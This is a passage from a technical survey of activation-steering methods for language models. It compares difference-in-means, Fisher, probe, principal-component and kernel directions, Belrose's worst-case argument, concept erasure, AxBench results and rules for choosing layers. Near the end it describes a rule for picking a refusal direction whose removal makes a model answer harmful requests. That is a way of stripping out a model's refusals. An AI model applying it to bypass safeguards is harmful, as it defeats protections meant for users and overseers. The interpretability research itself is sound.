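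The left side describes how activations tend to change as their score on the Fisher direction rises, and the right side is a multiple of $\Delta$. In the example, with sets of equal size, the Fisher weights $(0.5, 4)$ give $(4.5, 2.25)$, which is $2.25 \times (2, 1)$. In Yao and colleagues' terms, the Fisher direction is a readout and the difference in means is the corresponding displacement. Experiments are needed to show which of them changes a model's behaviour more.

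### Classification loss

A logistic-regression probe doesn't compare means or spreads explicitly. It assigns each activation a probability of belonging to the positive set,

$$p(+ \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The direction is $w / \|w\|$. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, compute both this direction and the difference in means for refusal, from harmful and harmless requests, and for toxicity, from toxic and benign statements about demographic groups.

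With enough data and well-behaved sets, the probe's direction is the Fisher direction. If both sets are Gaussian with the same covariance, the logarithm of the odds that $a$ came from the positive set is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu^+)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu^+) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu^-)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu^-) + \text{constant}$$

The terms quadratic in $a$ cancel in the log-odds, leaving $a \cdot \Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ plus a constant. Logistic regression fits a linear function to these log-odds, so its weights approach $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ as the sets grow.

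Real prompt sets are rarely large enough for the loss to have a minimum. A flat boundary can perfectly split any 500 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels, so a probe will usually classify every training text correctly even if the labels are random. Multiplying $w$ by 10 then raises all the correct probabilities further, so the loss can always be lowered. The direction therefore depends on when training stops and on the penalty for large weights.

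When training starts from zero weights, the probe gives every text a probability of one half, and for sets of equal size the first step moves $w$ exactly along $\Delta$. A probe stopped very early therefore has the same direction as the difference in means. Im and Li note that later steps can move it far from that direction, especially with few samples. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the probe's direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest empty strip between the two sets.

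A maximum-margin probe leans towards whatever varies most. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show why. In whitened coordinates, with $v_k$ the weight on the $k$-th axis and $\lambda_k$ the variance of the original data along that axis, the squared length of $w$ is

$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

The penalty for putting weight on an axis is smaller when the axis has higher variance. A probe can therefore use a confound such as text length with little penalty if the confound varies widely and partly matches the labels.

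One test of this used artificial data with 1,000 training examples. One feature reflected the true label. A second, on a scale five times larger, agreed with the label 90% of the time in training but only half the time in testing. Ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the larger, misleading feature. Whitening the data first gave nearly perfect test accuracy when there were fewer extra noise features than examples, and still helped considerably when there were more. But the probe could find the better feature only because the misleading one was wrong for a tenth of the training examples, so whitening can't help with a confound that matches the labels in every text.

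### Principal components of the pair differences

The difference within pair $i$ is $d_i = a_i^+ - a_i^-$. Zou and colleagues used the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction that maximises their variance. This method doesn't need a set of labelled means, but maximising variance is a different goal from separating the two sets, and it doesn't ensure that the direction represents the concept.

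Centring also matters more than descriptions of the method suggest. Standard principal component analysis first centres the data by subtracting their average. Here the data are the differences between paired activations, and their average is $\Delta$, which is what the researcher is looking for. Im and Li give the extreme case, in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector. The differences are then identical, so no variance remains after centring and the component is undefined, whereas the difference in means would recover the vector exactly.

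Two published versions avoid this. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), the researchers multiply each difference by $+1$ or $-1$ at random, which brings the average close to zero before centring. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, includes a variant that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its members. That leaves $d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$, whose average is exactly zero. In both cases the component comes from the matrix

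$$\mathbb{E}\big[dd^\top\big] = \Delta\Delta^\top + C$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the differences around their average. If the first term is large compared with $C$, the result is close to the difference in means. EasySteer's other variant applies the analysis directly to the differences. If the routine centres them, only $C$ is left.

In the two-dimensional example, a stronger correlation within pairs brings the uncentred component closer to the difference in means. If the two texts in a pair are no more alike than random texts, $C$ is $2\Sigma$, and the uncentred component is $(0.98, 0.18)$, which has a cosine of 0.96 with the difference in means. If the activations in a pair have a correlation of 0.9, $C$ shrinks to a tenth of that and the cosine rises to 0.998. The centred version gives $(1, 0)$ in both cases, with a gap of 2, a spread of 2 and a ratio of only 1.

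That example favours the method because the noisiest coordinate also has the larger mean difference. If $\Delta$ is instead $(0, 1)$ and the partners are unrelated, both versions return $(1, 0)$, along which the mean difference is zero. Something similar can happen with real activations. When Im and Li plotted a chat model's activations for corrigibility, the two sets separated along the difference in means and along a classifier's direction, but not along the principal component, which was nearly at right angles to the direction in which the sets differed.

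A principal component also has no natural sign, since $v$ and $-v$ account for the same variance. EasySteer compares the two sets' average projections and reverses the vector if the negative set has the higher average. Without this check, a researcher could steer a model towards toxicity while trying to reduce it.

It is possible to keep variance as the goal and make it more selective. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses activations for several concepts at once and looks for directions along which the target concept varies and the others don't. For a unit vector, the objective is

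$$u^\top S_{\text{target}}\,u - r\,u^\top \bar{S}_{\text{others}}\,u$$

where each $S$ measures variation around a centre shared by all the concepts, $\bar{S}_{\text{others}}$ is the average over the other concepts, and $r$ sets how heavily their variation counts. The solutions are the leading eigenvectors of $S_{\text{target}} - r\bar{S}_{\text{others}}$. The researchers keep several of them and project the target's mean shift onto the space they span.

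In the experiment with a deliberate 90% topic imbalance, the unprojected shift had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction of the overrepresented topic. Projection reduced the cosine to 0.07, although the procedure used no topic labels. The procedure does, however, need data for other concepts that vary in the same irrelevant ways.

A ratio can replace the subtraction. Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026) used one in *Who Moved My Z Boson?* for a model that generates particle collisions, with gradients of a particle pair's mass instead of activations. They squared the responses before averaging so that positive and negative ones wouldn't cancel.

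### Distances that compare more than the means

Two sets can have the same average and still differ. Perhaps a model's activations for polite requests are all alike, while those for rude requests scatter widely in both directions around the same point. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance takes some account of this. It is the smallest average squared distance over which one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, give the formula for Gaussian distributions of any dimension. For one-dimensional projections with means $m^+$ and $m^-$ and spreads $s^+$ and $s^-$, it reduces to

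$$W_2^2 = (m^+ - m^-)^2 + (s^+ - s^-)^2$$

If the two sets have equal covariances, the second term is zero for every $u$, so maximising the distance means maximising the gap, and the answer is again the difference in means. The covariances don't have to be spherical, because the second term depends only on the difference between the two spreads. The Fisher ratio, by contrast, measures the gap relative to the spread.

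With unequal covariances, the direction that maximises the distance can be quite different from the difference in means. Suppose $\Delta = (2, 1)$ and the positive set stay as before, but the negative set's variance on the second coordinate rises from 0.25 to 16. The squared distance between the sets is then about 5.5 along the difference in means, but $1^2 + (0.5 - 4)^2 = 13.25$ along the second coordinate, nearly all of it from the difference in spread. This difference is real but not much use for activation addition, because adding the same vector to every activation shifts a set without changing its spread. Changing the spread takes a transport map, which can stretch the activations as well as shift them.

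*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) turns differences in spread into differences in means. The method multiplies each activation by a large random matrix, which maps it into a larger space, and then applies a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The function's output is a weighted sum of the number and its absolute value, and the average absolute value depends on the spread. If two sets both have mean 0 but have spreads of 1 and 3, their average absolute values are 0.80 and 2.39. The difference in means in the larger space can therefore capture a difference between the sets that their original means don't show. The method adds the resulting vector to the activation in the larger space, then maps the activation back to the original space.

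The maximum mean discrepancy extends this idea to a chosen family of functions. It is the largest difference between a function's average over one set and its average over the other, among all functions $f$ in the family with size at most 1. If the family contains only the linear functions $f(a) = u \cdot a$, this is the same problem as at the start of this section, and the best function is projection onto the difference in means. A richer family allows curved functions.

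Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, steer with such a function. A kernel $k(x, y)$ measures the similarity of two activations, and each activation $x$ gets the score

$$\Pi(x) = \frac{1}{n^+}\sum_j k(x, a_j^+) - \frac{1}{n^-}\sum_i k(x, a_i^-)$$

which is its average similarity to the positive set minus its average similarity to the negative set. Steering moves $x$ in the direction that raises the score fastest. With the linear kernel $k(x, y) = x \cdot y$, this direction is $\Delta$ everywhere. Their default is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, for which each stored example contributes

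$$\nabla_x k(x, y) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,k(x, y)\,(y - x)$$

Each positive example pulls the activation towards itself and each negative example pushes it away. Examples much further from the activation than $\sigma$ have little effect. $\sigma$ is set to the median distance between activations.

Suppose the activations are one-dimensional, with the negative examples at 0 and the positive examples split equally between $-3$ and $3$. The difference in means is zero, so activation addition leaves every activation unchanged. With $\sigma = 2$, the kernel method moves an activation at 0.5 to the right and one at $-0.5$ to the left, each towards the nearer group of positive examples.

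The result changes with the input, so it is no longer a feature direction in the ordinary sense. There is no single vector to compare across layers or remove by projection, and the method has to keep the example activations and compare each new activation with them. Abdullaev and colleagues usually take one step of fixed length to limit computation.

### When the methods agree

Several of these methods give the same direction when both sets have the same spherical covariance, meaning that the spread is equal in every direction. Then $\Sigma = s^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta = \Delta/s^2$, so the Fisher direction points along the difference in means. Logistic regression also gives this direction when the sets are large and Gaussian. The uncentred principal component does too if the pairs are unrelated, since adding equal variance in every direction doesn't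 change which direction has the most.

The Fisher direction and the difference in means also coincide under a weaker condition, when $\Delta$ lies along one of the axes of the cloud. In the example, $\Delta = (0, 1)$ would satisfy this condition.

Pham and colleagues point out that the two remain close if the spread is not too uneven. A standard inequality puts a number on this. If the largest variance is $\kappa$ times the smallest, the cosine between $\Delta$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ is at least

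$$\frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{\kappa + 1}$$

In the example, $\kappa = 16$, so the cosine had to be at least 0.47, and it was 0.55. For $\kappa = 1{,}000$, the lower bound is only 0.06. A low cosine between a probe and the difference in means therefore doesn't necessarily show that they represent different concepts, since uneven variance could also cause it.

### More dimensions than prompts

The formula $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ is difficult to use in practice because it requires an estimate of the covariance matrix. For an activation of size 4,096, the difference in means has 4,096 entries to estimate, but the covariance matrix has $4{,}096 \times 4{,}097 / 2$, or about 8.4 million, distinct entries. Braun worked with 250 pairs. The deviations of 250 activations from their mean span at most 249 dimensions, so the two sets together span at most 498. In the remaining dimensions, of which there are at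 least 3,598, the estimated within-set spread is exactly zero.

The matrix then has no inverse, and the Fisher ratio has no maximum. Along some directions, all the positive texts have the same projection and all the negative texts share a different one, so the gap is positive, the spread is zero and the ratio is infinite. The spread is zero because there are too few examples to show the variation that new texts would have.

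The usual remedy is to add a constant to every variance before inverting:

$$u_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta$$

With the added term, no variance is below $\lambda$, so the inverse always exists. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) uses this formula for refusal, but computes the covariance from the compliant prompts alone. The paper includes the added term to improve stability in high dimensions and reduce overfitting to small samples.

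Changing $\lambda$ also moves the result between the two main methods. When $\lambda$ is very large, $\Sigma$ hardly matters and the result is the difference in means. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the covariance has more influence. In the two-dimensional example, setting $\lambda$ to the average variance of 2.125 gives the direction $(0.61, 0.79)$, with a gap of 2.02, a spread of 1.29 and a ratio of 1.57. The gap is nine tenths of the largest possible, and the ratio is about a quarter higher than with the difference in means.

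Sadeghi and Becker point out that when the matrix has no inverse, shrinking $\lambda$ towards zero moves the direction towards the part of $\Delta$ that lies outside all the within-set deviations. The estimated spread along this limiting direction is zero, so it separates the training texts perfectly. But it is not the true Fisher direction, because it discards everything the data show about how the sets vary.

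The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activations. In the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per dimension was about 0.01 for a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 for a Gemma model. A $\lambda$ of 1 would dominate the covariance in the Llama model but have almost no effect on a typical dimension in the Gemma model. Sadeghi and Becker therefore express $\lambda$ as a multiple of the average variance.

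Another way to choose the amount is shrinkage, which replaces the estimated covariance with a weighted average of itself and a simpler matrix, such as one with equal variance in every direction. With that matrix, weighting the two equally is the same as setting $\lambda$ to the average variance. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) uses the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which calculates the weight that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance. Holstege and colleagues use a later version that adjusts the variance along each axis separately.

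These formulas are designed to estimate the covariance matrix accurately, but an accurate estimate can still give an inaccurate direction, because inverting the matrix magnifies errors in the smallest variances. If the true variance along some axis is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.001, that axis gets ten times the weight it should. It is therefore worth trying several values of $\lambda$ on validation prompts, including one large enough to reproduce the difference in means.

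## Does the direction that best separates the sets also best change behaviour?

The direction that best separates the sets often isn't the one that best changes behaviour. Any information about which set a text came from is enough to separate them, but a direction changes behaviour only if it alters something that later layers use. The difference in means often steers better than a probe that detects the concept just as well, and a vector trained for its effect on the output can steer better than both.

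### Why a good detector can steer badly

Suppose one coordinate of an activation reflects toxicity plus text length, and another reflects length alone. Let $t$ be 1 for toxic texts and 0 for harmless ones, and let $\ell$ be the length, with the same average in both sets:

$$a = (t + \ell,\ \ell)$$

The difference in means is $\Delta = (1, 0)$. Projections onto it are noisy because length varies. A probe with weights $(1, -1)$ removes this noise by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. Its score is exactly $t$, so it classifies every example correctly.

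Steering along the probe's direction, $(1, -1)$, also lowers the length coordinate, which has nothing to do with toxicity. The effect depends on how later layers use the activation. If they use only the first coordinate, a step of length 1 changes that coordinate by 0.71 along the probe's direction and by 1 along the difference in means. If they subtract length as the probe does, the same step changes the result by 1.41 along the probe's direction and by 1 along the difference in means, so the probe's direction is better.

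A probe can also rely on a signal that does not affect later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured how strongly a model's output responds to small steps in different directions, using four models and 50 concepts. Depending on the model, the response was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions. These directions changed from text to text. Steps along the difference in means had 26% more capacity to change the output than steps along a probe's direction, and 90% more than random steps.

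Capacity covers any change in the output, wanted or not. But when Shafran and Geva restricted probe training to the sensitive directions, the median steering effect rose by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. Many directions can apparently detect a concept about equally well, and nothing in ordinary training favours the ones that affect later layers.

### Belrose's worst-case argument

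A researcher usually doesn't know how later layers read a concept. Nora Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, showed that the difference in means is the safest choice in that situation. Suppose that later layers compute a score from the activation $x$,

$$\eta(x) = \beta \cdot x + \alpha$$

with unknown weights $\beta$. The score may represent something slightly different from the researcher's labels. For example, labels for truth may contain popular misconceptions that the model doesn't share. Belrose assumes only that the score is an admissible predictor of the labels, which means that it has a lower average loss than any constant, that is, any predictor that gives every text the same score. The loss must be convex and must not rise when a score moves towards the correct label. The usual loss for training probes meets both conditions.

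The argument has three steps.

1. **Every admissible predictor has $\beta \cdot \Delta > 0$.** Suppose instead that $\beta \cdot \Delta \leq 0$, so the positive texts score no higher on average than the negative ones. Replace each text's score with the average for its set. Because the loss is convex, this can't increase the average loss. Now replace both averages with the overall average. The positive texts' score rises or stays the same, and the negative texts' score falls or stays the same, so the loss still can't increase. Every text now has the same score. A constant therefore does at least as well as the original predictor, which contradicts the assumption that it was admissible.
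2. **Any weights with $\beta \cdot \Delta > 0$ can be made admissible.** This only takes a suitable positive scale and offset.
3. **Only the difference in means is always safe.** A step of length 1 along $u$ changes the score by $\beta \cdot u$. Along $\Delta$, this change is positive for every admissible predictor, by step 1. For any other direction, there are weights that have a positive product with $\Delta$ and a negative product with $u$. Step 2 turns them into an admissible predictor, and steering along $u$ would then move the score the wrong way.

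In the toxicity example, later layers might use the weights $(1, 3)$, which give longer texts a higher toxicity score. A step along the difference in means raises that score by 1, while a step of the same length along the perfect probe's direction lowers it by 1.41.

### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. If we shrink an admissible predictor's weights towards zero and adjust the offset, it still beats every constant predictor, but steering changes its score less. The worst-case effect of steering along the difference in means can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero. The difference in means is still the direction with the best worst-case effect, because the worst case for every other direction is negative.

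The guarantee also applies to confounds. If the toxic texts are also shorter, a score for shortness is an admissible predictor of the toxicity labels, so adding the difference in means raises that score too. The theorem therefore implies side effects when the sets are poorly matched.

The strongest assumption is that the readout is linear, but the layers that follow an activation are not. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a case where steering with the difference in means had the opposite of the expected effect. They asked a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference in means separated the two kinds of question perfectly. Adding it should have made the model more likely to refuse to answer, but the model refused less often and made up more answers.

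Without steering, the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. If it declined most of the rest and rarely declined questions about real entities, a linear score controlling refusal would probably have been higher for the invented entities, and the vector should have raised that score. The result therefore suggests that the linear assumption failed. Galeone and colleagues attribute the result to a mechanism that copies the name from the question into the answer and outweighs the model's signal that the name is unfamiliar.

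The same model always wrapped JSON, a data format, in code-block markers. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output weights for the marker from those for an opening brace. The resulting direction both detected this habit and, when added, stopped it on every test question. But it was almost perpendicular to the difference in means for the same habit, so the prompt sets alone would have given a different vector.

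### Erasing a concept

Belrose's argument also explains a result about removing concepts. LEACE, a method Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, edits activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess. EleutherAI reports that, for a concept that is either present or absent, neutralising the difference-in-means direction is necessary and sufficient to prevent such prediction.

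This follows from the first two steps above. If the two sets have the same mean, then $\Delta = 0$, so no weights have a positive product with it and no linear predictor is admissible. If the means differ, the weights $\beta = \Delta$ have a positive product with $\Delta$, and some scaled version of them is admissible. Removing all linear information about a binary concept is therefore equivalent to making the two means equal.

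EleutherAI gives the smallest edit that makes the means equal when every text's label is known. If the sets are the same size, the edit subtracts $\Delta/2$ from each positive activation and adds $\Delta/2$ to each negative one, so the means meet halfway. Removing each activation's component along $\Delta$ also makes the means equal and doesn't need labels for new texts, but it changes the activations more. Removing the component along a probe's direction may leave the means different. In the toxicity example, removing the component along $(1, -1)$ leaves a mean difference of $(0.5, 0.5)$, which a new probe could find.

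Even perfect linear erasure can leave information that a nonlinear network can use. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on data edited with the label-based method often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The edit shifts each activation according to its label, so it adds new information about that label.

### When the difference in means is the shortest way across

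Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, give a condition under which the difference in means is also the shortest route from one class to the other. It has two parts:

- The activations of both classes together have an elliptical distribution, so that points of equal density form an ellipsoid around the overall mean.
- A flat boundary separates the classes perfectly and is perpendicular to one of the ellipsoid's axes.

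The proof pairs each activation with its mirror image, which has the opposite coordinate along one axis parallel to the boundary. The two have the same density and lie on the same side of the boundary, so they belong to the same class. Averaging over a class therefore cancels every coordinate except the one perpendicular to the boundary. Both class means lie on that perpendicular axis, so $\Delta$ points straight across the boundary, and a step in any other direction must be longer to cross it.

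Under this condition, however, the Fisher direction is the same as the difference in means, so the result gives no reason to prefer the difference in means. The condition is also strict, because there is no obvious reason for a real boundary to be perpendicular to any axis. Bodin and colleagues call this second part of the condition mild because the axis can have any amount of variance. In experiments by Sadeghi and Becker, directions near the best probes had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference in means, whereas under the condition the cosine would be 1, apart from sampling error.

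### Between the probe and the difference in means

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions along the whole path between the two, using the formula $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta$ with 13 values of $\lambda$, as well as the difference in means itself. A direction can seem effective just because it disrupts the model more, so they compared all the directions at the same level of side effect, measured as the average change in next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

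Detection was best when $\lambda$ was close to the average variance. At that setting, a random text with the concept scored higher than a random text without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference in means. Steering worked best when $\lambda$ was between 10 and 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference in means.

For truthfulness, the effect of steering was the increase in the model's preference for the true answer over the most likely false one. At the setting that was best or nearly best for detection, the probe's effect in the three models was 21%, 25% and 64% as large as that of the difference in means. A simple rule that counts only the part of the push along $\Delta$ predicted 38%, 33% and 33%. The rule was roughly right for two of the models, which suggests that in those two, most of the probe's other components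 did little except use up the permitted side effect.

The sentiment results differed at first, partly because the researchers computed the directions on different texts from those they steered on. They computed them from the first 120 words of each review, then steered on its first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". In this setup, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and directions in between steered 27 to 56% better. When the researchers used the same short texts for both steps, the advantage of the in-between directions disappeared in two models and fell to 31% in the third. For truthfulness, however, an in-between direction still had nearly twice the effect of the difference in means in the Gemma model when the texts matched, mainly because the difference in means had become weaker.

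The difference in means isn't always the best direction for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied which of two conflicting instructions a Llama model follows. The difference in means separated the cases best, but it reached a steering score of only 0.16 and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four probes, each trained on one kind of conflict, reached 0.53. Separation can also fail to predict how steering affects individual cases. In a medical setting, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation ($-0.002$) between a probe's confidence about a case and the effect of steering on it.

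### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest benchmark among these comparisons. It tests detection and steering on 500 concepts for each of four settings (two layers in each of two Gemma models). The concepts come from labels for features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into a few features from a large learned dictionary.

Each concept has 144 training texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote replies containing the concept, and the Gemma model wrote ordinary replies without it. The detection test also includes hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

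To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten everyday instructions for each concept and tried 14 steering strengths. A language model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 separately for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the strength and the other half to calculate the reported score.

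| Method | Detection (chance = 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Principal component of differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoReFT, light fine-tuning of activations | – | 0.741 |
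| Full fine-tuning, smaller model only | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA, light fine-tuning of weights | – | 0.615 |

The difference in means and the probe were practically tied for detection, but the difference in means scored 0.239 out of 2 for steering, more than twice the probe's score. That is still poor, and asking the model to include the concept scored nearly four times as high. Choosing sparse-autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept, instead of by their labels, raised their detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

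The training data may have contributed to the low score. Different models wrote the positive and negative texts, so the difference in means also contains the difference between GPT-4o-mini's style and Gemma's. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 for detection, which suggests that most of these concepts can be detected from vocabulary alone. The ranking may therefore not hold for refusal or social bias, where the behaviour matters more than the words.

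### Later results on the same benchmark

The original setup made some methods score too low. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled sparse-autoencoder features using the tags on Stack Exchange posts. On topics from several forums, the features then steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though still worse than prompting. They also found that the automatic judge gave a concept score of 0 to some replies that clearly contained the right topic. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 on the smaller model after choosing among four learning rates.

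*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared newer steering methods at layer 20 of both models. Its best method learns a direction for every layer, and how strongly to apply it at each token, by imitating how a written instruction changes the activations.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
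| Trained directions, all layers, strength set per token | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

Activation steering therefore now outperforms prompting on this part of the benchmark, but the smaller model's replies became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

The most informative comparison is between the difference in means and the trained constant vector. Both are single vectors added at one layer, but the trained vector scored almost three times as high on the larger model. This is consistent with Belrose's theorem, which concerns the best choice of direction when the readout weights $\beta$ are unknown. If a researcher knew $\beta$, it would be the best direction to use. Training a vector through the later layers gives the researcher some information about $\beta$ that the two sets of activations alone don't provide.

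## How are the layer and the strength chosen?

Computing the difference in means at every layer and several token positions produces many candidate directions. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) used the last five tokens of the prompt template, which come after the user's message. That gives 160 candidates for a model with 32 layers and 400 for one with 80. Trying several strengths multiplies the number of tests. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers prose between calm and stormy weather, tested 28 layers at 8 strengths, or 224 settings.

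The raw distance between the two sets' mean activations is a poor guide to the best layer. Activation vectors generally get longer with depth, and the distance between the means tends to grow with them, so choosing the layer with the largest distance would favour late layers whether or not they affect the behaviour.

### Scoring candidates by behaviour

The most direct rule is to steer with each candidate and measure what happens on a validation set. For refusal, Arditi and colleagues' 2024 rule, as Siu and colleagues summarise it, is

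$$u^* = \arg\max_u \text{Comply}(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Induce}(u) \geq \tau, \quad \text{KL}(u) \leq 0.1$$

Comply measures how effectively removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests, and Induce measures how effectively adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the edit changes next-token probabilities on harmless prompts. The rule also excludes the last fifth of the layers.

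It scores refusal from the probability of opening tokens such as "I", which avoids generating whole replies. But this method counts a reply that begins "I can do that!" as a refusal and misses refusals that begin "Here's why I cannot help".

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chooses the layer first and the coefficient second. Let $G^+(\ell)$ be the largest rise in the behaviour from any positive coefficient at layer $\ell$, and $G^-(\ell)$ the largest fall from any negative one. The layer is

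$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell \big[G^+(\ell) + G^-(\ell)\big]$$

At that layer, Raj takes the coefficient with the largest effect in the desired direction that satisfies

$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \geq -\varepsilon$$

where $L_k$ is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$. The three benchmarks cover academic knowledge, science questions and common sense.

Across seven behaviours, the best layers were 11 to 13 of 32 in a Llama 2 model but 17 to 19 of 28 in a Qwen model, so a layer that works well in one model may work poorly in another. When benchmark scores could fall by at most 1 percentage point, the best permitted coefficient was zero in 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction, compared with only one when the limit was 3 points. These limits protect only the abilities that the benchmarks test. At the 3-point limit, accuracy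 on school mathematics problems, which the benchmarks did not include, fell by an average of 10 points, though the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

### Ranking layers by separation

Steering with every candidate is expensive. A cheaper rule ranks layers by the discriminability index, the gap between the sets' projections relative to their spread:

$$d'_\ell = \frac{|m^+_\ell - m^-_\ell|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s^+_\ell)^2 + (s^-_\ell)^2\big]}}$$

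Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and spread of each set's projections onto the difference in means at layer $\ell$. Dividing by the spread removes the scale of the activations, so layers can be compared. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) had already found that the index predicted which of 36 behaviours were easy to steer, but only at one layer of one model.

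Hundia and colleagues used this index to choose the layer. Their full search covered 22 layers at 5 strengths, which took 110 steered runs for each behaviour. Searching only the layer with the highest index took 5 runs, and searching the top three layers took 15. The table gives the median share of the best layer's improvement that each shorter search achieved.

| Where they read the activation | Top layer | Best of the top three |
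|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, multiple choice | 83% | 97% |
| Average over a written reply | 89% | 100% |
| Last prompt token, before a written reply | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of a written reply | 33% | 90% |

Some cases are much worse than the medians. For hallucination in the Llama model, with activations from the last prompt token, the top-ranked layer scored 0.44 out of 1, while the best layer scored 0.97. Trying three layers raised the score only to 0.60.

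*What Can We Actually Steer?* concludes, less favourably, that measures of separation predict steering success poorly. Its evidence includes larger prompt sets that steered better despite a smaller raw distance. But this evidence may not apply to the discriminability index, which also accounts for the spread.

The index also comes out too high if researchers compute it on the same texts they used to find the direction. Suppose two sets of 300 texts each have no systematic difference, and their activations vary independently and equally across 4,096 coordinates. Chance differences between the means would still give an index of about $\sqrt{2 \times 4{,}096/300} = 5.2$. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, so the inflation should be much smaller, but held-out texts would give a fairer figure.

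### Requiring projections of opposite sign

Dang and Ngo steer at several layers and use a yes-or-no test to decide which. They first choose one direction for the whole model, taking the layer's difference in means that has the highest average cosine similarity with those of all the layers. Calling this direction $u$, they keep layer $\ell$ only if

$$(\mu^+_\ell \cdot u)(\mu^-_\ell \cdot u) < 0$$

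which means that the two sets' average projections have opposite signs. In the Qwen model they examined closely, both averages were near zero in the early layers and moved to opposite sides in the middle ones.

This test depends on where the average projections fall relative to zero. Averages of 9 and 3 fail despite a gap of 6, while 0.1 and −0.1 pass. An offset shared by all activations can therefore cause the test to exclude a layer that separates the sets well.

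In tests on eight models, perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about each next token, never crossed the threshold that Dang and Ngo had set for unstable text. On one 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems stayed at 88%, whereas ordinary activation addition reduced it to zero. The selection rule accounts for only part of these results, because Dang and Ngo also rotated the activations instead of adding a vector to them. They report that dropping either the rule or the rotation made the results much worse.

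### COSMIC

Siu and colleagues test each candidate by its effect on later activations, without looking at the model's replies. If a direction represents refusal, adding it to harmless prompts should make their activations resemble those of harmful prompts, and removing it from harmful prompts should do the reverse. With $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ the average activations for harmless and harmful prompts, the rule is

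$$u^* = \arg\max_u \big[\cos(\bar{a}_{+u}, \bar{b}) + \cos(\bar{b}_{-u}, \bar{a})\big]$$

where $+u$ and $-u$ mark activations after adding or removing the candidate. The averages come from the tenth of the layers in which the two sets are least similar.

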